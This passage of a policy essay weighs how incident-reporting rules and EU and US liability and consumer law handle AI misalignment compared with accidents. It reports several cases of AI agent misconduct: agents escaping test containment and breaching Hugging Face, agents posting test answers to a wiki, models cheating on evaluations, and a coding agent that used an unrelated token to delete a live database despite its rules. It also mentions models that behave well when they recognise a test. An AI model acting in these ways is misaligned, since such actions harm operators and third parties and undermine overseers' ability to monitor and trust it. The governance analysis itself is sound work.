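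A related entry, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, covers several escapes, including the one at Hugging Face. It is labelled a hazard, on the grounds that there was "no indication of realized harm". An AI system generated the labels on both entries, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official views. The contradiction is therefore not evidence of the OECD's position, but anyone counting incidents from the monitor would get a different total depending on which entry they used.

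The UN panel treats the same events as evidence of misalignment. In its brief, the panel calls them one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of a route to loss of control in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with human intentions. It explains how training can produce such behaviour, for instance through reward hacking. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it cautions that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

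The same incident can be both a malfunction and misalignment, since the International AI Safety Report classes misaligned behaviour as a type of malfunction. A company that thinks its test environment malfunctioned will repair the environment, but if it thinks the agents were misaligned, it also has to examine their training and any other models trained the same way. OpenAI addressed both problems in its account, calling for better alignment as well as stronger protections and monitoring during tests.

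Under the EU's reporting rules, a provider does not need to diagnose misalignment before filing a report, but Article 55 requires it to describe possible corrective measures, and the right measures depend on the cause. Regnier said companies had to be "quite precise and accurate" about these measures. If the agents that used the wiki had learned in training to look for places to share answers, just blocking their access to that site would correct very little.

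### What a harm threshold misses

Gomez and colleagues tried to identify incidents that reporting criteria overlook. They designed eight criteria, drawing on rules from health, finance and other fields, and applied them to ten incidents and variations on those incidents. Under the criteria, five incidents called for escalation to an international response, two called for a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. They then used the difficulties they encountered to identify weaknesses in existing laws.

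One weakness is that most triggers require confirmed harm, even when a developer can see the dangerous event but not its consequences. If somebody stole a model's weights, for example, the developer might detect the theft but never learn what the thief did with them. Gomez and colleagues want a short list of events, including loss of developer control, that trigger escalation immediately. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox, without waiting for an outbreak.

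They also criticise laws that assess each incident alone. The EU's digital resilience rules for finance require firms to combine related incidents that have the same root cause. Applied to agents, such a rule could combine a thousand small deletions that no law would treat as serious individually. But someone would have to know the cause, because the deletions belong together only if they come from one flaw in a model rather than from a thousand different faulty filters.

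The financial rules also use several measurable thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, an interruption of more than 24 hours, or losses above €100,000. A similar scale for AI incidents would cover much of the range between a minor outage and a billion dollars of damage, but not the German wiki incident, where the loss was close to zero.

The study is clearly limited because Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents themselves and tested their own criteria instead of applying each law as a regulator would. Their case for early triggers is still convincing because it rests on what developers can and cannot observe. The Hugging Face breach, which became public after most of these laws had been written, is a good example of a warning that came without the harm required for reporting.

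### Reporting events that regulators can learn from

Arnold and Llerena propose basing reporting on how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They would include events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that reveal failures of safety and security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but events involving neither could also require one.

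The Hugging Face breach would easily qualify because it was unexpected, it demonstrated hacking ability, and OpenAI's containment had failed. The wiki would qualify too, even though it did no damage. The rental company's faulty filter would not, since it is already well known that a badly written script can delete too much.

The proposal also covers events inside AI companies, where the most capable models run first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Peter Wallich, a former UK government AI policy expert, told Kahn and Forlini that existing regulation was "fundamentally limited" because most of it does not cover internal use.

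The obvious objection to requiring a report for every incident is the volume. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If a developer ran a million test sessions a month and an agent cheated in one of every thousand, the developer would have to file 1,000 reports a month, and the AI Office's small evaluation unit would have to find the important ones.

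To limit the burden of reporting, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report most events periodically, in combined or anonymised form, and send urgent reports only for the most severe cases. During an emergency, a short notice would be enough at first, so that staff could concentrate on stopping the agent. Confidentiality rules would protect trade secrets. Arnold and Llerena would also let officials revise the list of reportable events over time, because a surprising event stops being informative once it has happened often.

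Because of that last feature, if cheating became so common that it no longer surprised anyone, it might disappear from the reports just as it started to cause more harm. Periodic counts would help, since a regulator could see the number rising even if it learned nothing new from any individual case.

A more serious problem is that the developer would decide what counts as informative. OpenAI could have said that an agent looking for answers outside its test was another example of a known form of cheating. The current laws have a similar weakness, and replacing "materially increased catastrophic risk" with "likely to change our understanding" would not remove it.

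A better rule would require a report whenever an agent acted without permission on a system outside the limits its developer had set, which a company can check in its logs. This rule would cover the Hugging Face and German wiki incidents without anyone having to decide what the agents wanted. It would also catch some harmless errors, such as an agent contacting the wrong server because of a typo, but that seems acceptable if the first report takes only a page. Officials could then use the broader idea of informativeness to choose which cases deserve a full investigation.

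The rule should not discourage testing. A developer that searches hard for dangerous behaviour will find more of it, so a simple count of reported incidents would make it look worse than a developer that barely looks. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies cannot avoid reports by skipping tests. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. It also recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

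GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. According to Mission Local, OpenAI voluntarily gave outside investigators access after the Hugging Face breach, but they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted appropriately given what it knew and when it knew it. A regulator would need that information to decide whether a report had come too late.

Finally, GovAI wants developers to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to its operator. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems but could not tell whose it was. It would not have found out through any reporting law if OpenAI had not identified the agent as its own.

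## Whether liability and consumer protection law mostly covers accidents

Once Hugging Face learned whose agents had broken into its systems, it knew whom it might sue. Liability law determines who must pay for harm after it has happened. Consumer protection law lets public authorities, and sometimes private parties, act against companies that deceive customers or treat them unfairly. Both developed around everyday problems such as exploding bottles and exaggerated advertisements, so people who worry about misalignment might suspect that these laws mostly cover accidents.

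The claim that liability and consumer protection law mostly covers accidents could be true in two ways. The wording of the law might exclude misalignment, so a victim would lose in court if the agent had learned the wrong goal rather than made an error. Or the wording might cover misalignment, but the law might do little to prevent it in practice.

### Liability without fault in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The new directive applies to products that go on the market after that date, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. The 1985 directive still governs older products, but an update that substantially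 changes an agent can make the agent a new product.

Under the new directive, a victim needs to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Suppose an agent controls the heating for an elderly man who lives alone. One night in January it turns the heating off, and he is hospitalized with hypothermia. The agent may have written a faulty script that mixed up his house with an empty one. A prankster may have hidden an instruction in an email that the agent read. Or the developer may have rewarded the agent in training for low energy bills, and it learned that a cold house is the cheapest to run.

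The man could make nearly the same claim in all three cases, because people are entitled to expect that a heating agent will not freeze them. If the agent was defective because it was too easy to hijack, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming the prankster. The directive also addresses learned behaviour in one of its recitals, the explanatory passages that help courts interpret a law. Under that recital, manufacturers are liable for harm from "unexpected behaviour" if they built the product so that it could develop such behaviour. This nearly describes misalignment and is good evidence that the directive's wording does not exclude it.

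The rules on proof also help. A court must presume that the agent was defective if the company withholds evidence it has to disclose, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The court must also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but the man would not have to explain how the AI system works inside. He could therefore win without knowing whether the cause was a script or a training score, which even a developer may be unable to tell.

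One defence could favour the makers of misaligned agents. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would rarely cover the faulty script, since a trial with two houses might have exposed the defect. It is much more likely to cover a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

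The defence is fairly narrow because the standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the company knew. A manufacturer that can still send updates also counts as controlling the product, so a testing method invented two years after the sale might defeat the defence. But a company could argue that knowing models sometimes cheat is different from being able to find this defect in this model, and courts will have to decide how specific the knowledge must be. An EU country can also remove the defence for a particular category of products if it can justify doing so in the public interest.

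The man could claim against the firm that sold the agent under its own brand and, if the underlying model was defective, against the model's developer too. Either could have to pay the full amount, and no contract can take away his claim. A developer that releases a model as open source outside any commercial activity is not liable, but a company that builds that model into a commercial agent is.

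### What PocketOS could have claimed

The directive limits who can claim, and for what, much more than it limits which causes of harm are covered. PocketOS, the car rental software company that lost its database in April 2026, is a good test of these limits.

PocketOS's coding agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, where programmers test changes before customers see them, when it had a problem with its login credentials. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent found an access token for the cloud provider, Railway, in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to delete the storage volume that contained the live database. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it.

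The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, according to Tom's Hardware. If that account is right, the deletion was an error, although searching an unrelated file for a way past an obstacle seems harder to excuse as a mistake. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, put more of the blame on Railway, which stored the backups on the same volume as the original data. Crane spent hours helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the missing data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

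The new directive cannot apply to an incident in April 2026. But suppose the same thing happened in the EU with an agent that went on sale in January 2027.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software company's database | No | Only natural persons can claim, and professional data do not count |
| The company's lost income during the outage | No | Lost money alone does not count |
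| The booking records of a self-employed car renter | No | The renter is a natural person, but the records are professional |
| The price of a holidaymaker's lost booking | Probably not | The holidaymaker is a natural person but has lost only money |
| Injuries to a driver, if the agent had deleted a warning about faulty brakes | Yes, if a defect in the agent caused them | Personal injury counts |

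The directive covers the cost of restoring private data. But even if these files had been private, Railway recovered them, and a victim who can get the files back for free has not necessarily lost anything.

The rules are oddly stricter for data than for objects. If an agent ruined a laptop used both at home and at work, the laptop's owner could claim compensation for it, but not for a contact list used for both purposes, because any professional use rules out compensation for data. The European Parliament and Council excluded such data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

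Purely financial loss is another large gap, and agents increasingly handle money. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give their login details to an agent will bear any losses themselves. The directive would not help those customers if they lost only money, whether the agent had misread an account number or had learned in training that completing payments earned a reward.

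The directive therefore covers some misalignment and excludes many accidents. It would not have covered PocketOS even if everyone agreed that the agent had made a simple error. The company would have had to rely on its contracts with Cursor and Railway, or on other national law, which the directive leaves in place.

### The liability law that the EU withdrew

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of the gap by making it easier to prove fault in claims under national law. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The directive would have helped less with misalignment that occurred despite reasonable precautions, because a claim would still have required somebody to be at fault.

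In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring such rules back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development.

Harm during testing can fall outside the product liability directive, which exempts a manufacturer that has neither placed its product on the market nor put it into service. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased. The victim was also a company, so it could not have claimed under the directive even if OpenAI had been selling that model. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes harm during testing as one of the subjects that recent incidents have brought into the European debate.

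Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The Act does impose preventive duties, but fines for breaching them do not compensate victims. Not everyone in the industry opposes new rules. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

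### Care and intent in US law

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, and most claims for damages fall under state law. A victim who sues for negligence must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Product liability can apply even if the company was careful, but courts do not always treat software as a product. A claim about a faulty design can also depend on whether a safer design was reasonably available.

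Negligence law covers misalignment that a careful company would have prevented, so the cause of the harm matters indirectly. The developer that rewarded the heating agent for low bills would probably lose, because it should have foreseen that the agent might save money by turning the heating off. But suppose the developer had also rewarded comfort, run every test that experts recommend and found nothing wrong, and the agent still turned out to have a harmful tendency. The developer might have taken reasonable care, in which case the man would have to bear the loss.

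The share of misalignment harms that liability law covers should grow as knowledge about misalignment spreads. A company that has published reports of its own models cheating on tests will find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have expected cheating.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This matters more for misalignment than for errors, because defendants would be more tempted to make that argument when an agent has pursued a goal that nobody gave it. But AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. The maker of the heating agent could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame.

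The wording of criminal law does leave misalignment out. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own. A thief who orders an agent to break into a bank has that intent, but if an agent breaks in because it is looking for the answers to a test, possibly no person does. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, and that current law might leave nobody liable.

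Weil's warning is convincing for offences that require intent, but some victims of such an agent could still win a civil case, since a company can be negligent without intending harm. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan similarly distinguishes consumer protection liability, which extends to what autonomous agents do, from criminal hacking laws, which may not.

The distinction matters because the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that existing law is inadequate and calls for changes that would make AI companies answer for how their systems behave and for catastrophic risks. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds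 essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

Two proposals in Congress would treat misalignment differently. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer would be liable if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. According to Stanciuc, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm even when they had been careful. If a developer used the best known safeguards and its agent hacked into a hospital anyway, the developer would have a good defence under the senators' bill but would have to pay under Trahan's. Only a rule like Trahan's would make developers pay for harm from misalignment that nobody knows how to detect.

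### Consumer protection and the "rogue" agent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, rejects the idea that agents are independent actors. At a Reuters event in Austin in September 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does so, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Brinsa, who reports the remarks, thinks they show how the agency will approach the next incident, but notes that no rule, statute or court decision yet supports them.

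Ferguson's position is sensible as a rule about who should pay. Software has no money and cannot go to prison, so calling an agent "rogue" should not relieve the company that trained it or gave it access of responsibility. The position also removes the need to decide whether the agent erred or was misaligned, because if the agent is only a tool, both are problems for the people responsible for it.

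Ferguson's account of the facts is less convincing. Ferguson said that when AI companies claimed a system had escaped human control, audit trails later showed it had followed instructions. At PocketOS, however, the agent broke written rules, though it never exceeded its access. On the German wiki, OpenAI's agents posted thousands of messages without permission. An investigator who assumes someone ordered the behavior could spend weeks looking for a bad instruction and never ask what the training had rewarded.

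Ferguson also takes a fairly narrow view of when a company breaks the law. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. In Ferguson's view, a company whose tool has both lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use the tool to break the law. The same day, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay, which had deceived consumers about what its AI could do. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

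The Rytr case was about misuse, so Ferguson's reasoning does not fully apply to an agent that causes harm without a dishonest customer. The DoNotPay case is more useful here. If a company advertises that its heating agent always puts the occupant's safety first, but its own tests show that the agent cuts the heating to save money, the advertisement is deceptive, and the FTC would not need to determine why the agent does this. A company that made no such promise would be harder to pursue for deception. The FTC could still call the practice unfair, but as Zweifel-Keegan recounts, Ferguson argued in the Rytr dissent that unfairness requires proof of a substantial injury that consumers could not avoid.

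The FTC may soon learn more about what companies have seen in their tests. It plans to seek information and testimony from executives at leading AI developers, including Anthropic, in an industry-wide investigation of dangers to consumers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Ferguson has also suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. That would let the agency act against a company for hiding an incident, even without a clear case over the incident itself.

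### The harms that lawsuits handle well

Even where a law's wording covers misalignment, the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a harm only if the company expects to pay for it. A company is most likely to expect this when the harm is frequent enough to predict, victims can trace it to the company, and the company has enough money to compensate them.

Suppose a million homes use the heating agent. Each year a software fault puts ten people in hospital, and the company pays each of them $200,000 in damages. That comes to $2 million a year, so the company would save money by spending $1 million on a permanent repair. An insurer could set a premium from a few years of records. The victims know who sold them the agent, and the company can easily afford the damages.

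Now suppose that every copy of the agent has learned to cut the heating when electricity becomes expensive. For years, prices stay low and the heating stays on. Then prices soar on the coldest night of a decade, and 10,000 people go to hospital. The company owes them $200,000 each, or $2 billion all at once. The legal claims are the same as before, but the company had no earlier claims from which it could have learned of the problem, and the insurer had no records from which to set a premium.

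An error, like misalignment, can affect every copy of an agent at once. But misalignment is more likely to stay hidden until conditions change, because a tendency that comes from training may not show up in any test that resembles the training.

Harm from some kinds of misalignment is also harder to trace. The mechanics whom the rental company's hiring agent rejected would see only a polite email. They would have no reason to suspect that the agent had learned to slant its summaries, so they would not sue. Someone harmed by an agent acting across the internet would not sue either if they could not tell whose agent it was.

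### When a company cannot pay

The hardest cases for liability law are harms that exceed what the responsible company can pay. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. A company can lose no more than its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the harm exceeds them.

Take a developer with assets of $10 billion. There is a 0.1% chance that its agents will cause $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is the probability multiplied by the damage:

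0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The company can pay at most $10 billion, so its expected liability is far smaller:

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

The threat of a lawsuit is therefore only 1% of the danger. The table compares this risk with an ordinary fault at the same company.

| | Ordinary fault | Catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 10% | 0.1% |
| Harm if it happens | $100 million | $1 trillion |
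| Expected harm | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Most the company can pay | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Expected liability | $10 million | $10 million |

Liability law gives the company the same financial incentive to prevent either event, even though the expected harm from the catastrophe is a hundred times greater. A $100 million safety measure that eliminated the risk of catastrophe would benefit the public far more than it cost, but the company would spend ten times as much as it saved.

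This calculation leaves out some reasons for caution. The people who run the company may care about the victims, or may be among them. A much richer company would also have more to lose, and one with assets of $1 trillion could in theory pay for everything. But much of a technology company's value is in its share price, which would probably collapse as the disaster unfolded.

The calculation does not depend on why the agents caused the harm. A software error that shut down power grids across a continent would leave victims as short of compensation as a misaligned agent that did the same. Saying that liability law mostly covers accidents therefore seems to confuse the cause of a harm with its size. Lawsuits can handle small cases of misalignment reasonably well, but they handle enormous accidents badly. The claim is closer to the truth for loss of control in the strict sense, since many of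 the worst scenarios involve misalignment and some leave nobody to sue.

The EU's product liability directive bars national law from capping the compensation a manufacturer owes. If the manufacturer is insolvent, countries may set up schemes to pay victims, preferably without public money. Such a scheme could help victims, but it would not make developers more careful unless they had to pay into it according to the risks they took. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance.

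### Paying for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed a way around the judgment-proof problem. He argued that when an agent causes a smaller harm that reveals a risk of a much larger one, courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. US courts usually reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without such conduct. He would also have lawmakers require AI developers to carry insurance.

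For the company in the example, expected liability falls short of expected harm by $990 million. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a near miss that reaches a court, and that either the near miss or the catastrophe might happen, but not both. The court could then close the gap with this award:

$990 million ÷ 0.1 = $9.9 billion

The company now faces a 10% chance of paying $9.9 billion, which it can just afford. This raises its expected liability by $990 million to the full $1 billion, so the $100 million safety measure would now be well worth buying.

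Weil's approach suits misalignment because a harmful tendency may first appear in a small incident. After the Hugging Face breach, ordinary compensation would cover only what Hugging Face spent on its response. Weil's approach would also charge the developer for the larger disaster it had risked.

Weil's approach is hard to apply because nobody knows the probability of the catastrophe, and the award depends heavily on it. If the chance is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the right award is $990 million, and if the chance is 1%, it is $99 billion, which the company cannot pay. Experts disagree about such risks by at least this much, and a jury would have to choose between their estimates. The approach could still improve on current law, since a rough estimate of a serious risk is probably better than treating it as zero. But awards that varied a hundredfold from one court to the next would be hard to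 defend as fair.

The US constitution is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards will be lawful if they exceed a single-digit multiple of the compensation. If a near miss cost its victim $1 million, a court could add perhaps $9 million, about a thousandth of the calculated amount. To award the full amount, courts would have to accept a much higher ratio for this type of case.

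The approach also works only if a near miss harms someone who can sue. The German wiki incident may have left no such victim, in which case a court could not award punitive damages. A capable agent that hid its tendencies might produce no near miss at all. A company that risked losing $9.9 billion over a small incident would also have a strong reason to conceal it, so Weil's proposal would work best alongside a duty to report incidents that do little damage.

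Compulsory insurance would give the insurer a financial reason to look for misalignment before any harm or near miss. If the developer had to carry enough cover to make $100 billion available to victims, the expected payment for the catastrophe would rise from $10 million to $100 million. To keep that figure down, the insurer might charge less for agents that cannot change their own permissions, or refuse to cover agents whose developer will not allow outside tests.

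But $100 million is still only a tenth of the expected harm, and insurers can run out of money too. They also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, so they might set them almost at random or exclude the largest risks. If nobody would sell the required cover, the insurance rule would effectively ban the most capable agents. Some people would welcome a ban, but lawmakers should make that decision openly rather than leave it to insurance companies.

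### A lawsuit to stop development

Plaintiffs in a recent California case are trying to use the law to do more than compensate people after accidents. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

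Even a company with few assets can obey an order to stop, so the judgment-proof problem does not arise here. The plaintiffs also do not have to wait for a catastrophe. If they won, a consumer protection law would have done more to prevent misalignment than most rules lawmakers wrote specifically for AI.

However, the lawsuit has not been won, so it is so far evidence only of what the law might allow. California generally requires private plaintiffs who bring such claims to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. A customer who paid for a faulty heating agent can meet that requirement much more easily than someone who objects to a disaster that has not happened, so the nonprofits may have to show that AI development has already caused them such a loss.

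The judge would also have to decide which models count as the most advanced and what evidence of safety would be enough to lift the order. Both sides could call experts, but a court sees only the evidence the parties bring and has no staff of its own to test a model. A court could more easily order a company to keep a promise the company had already made, such as to run a particular safety test before each release.
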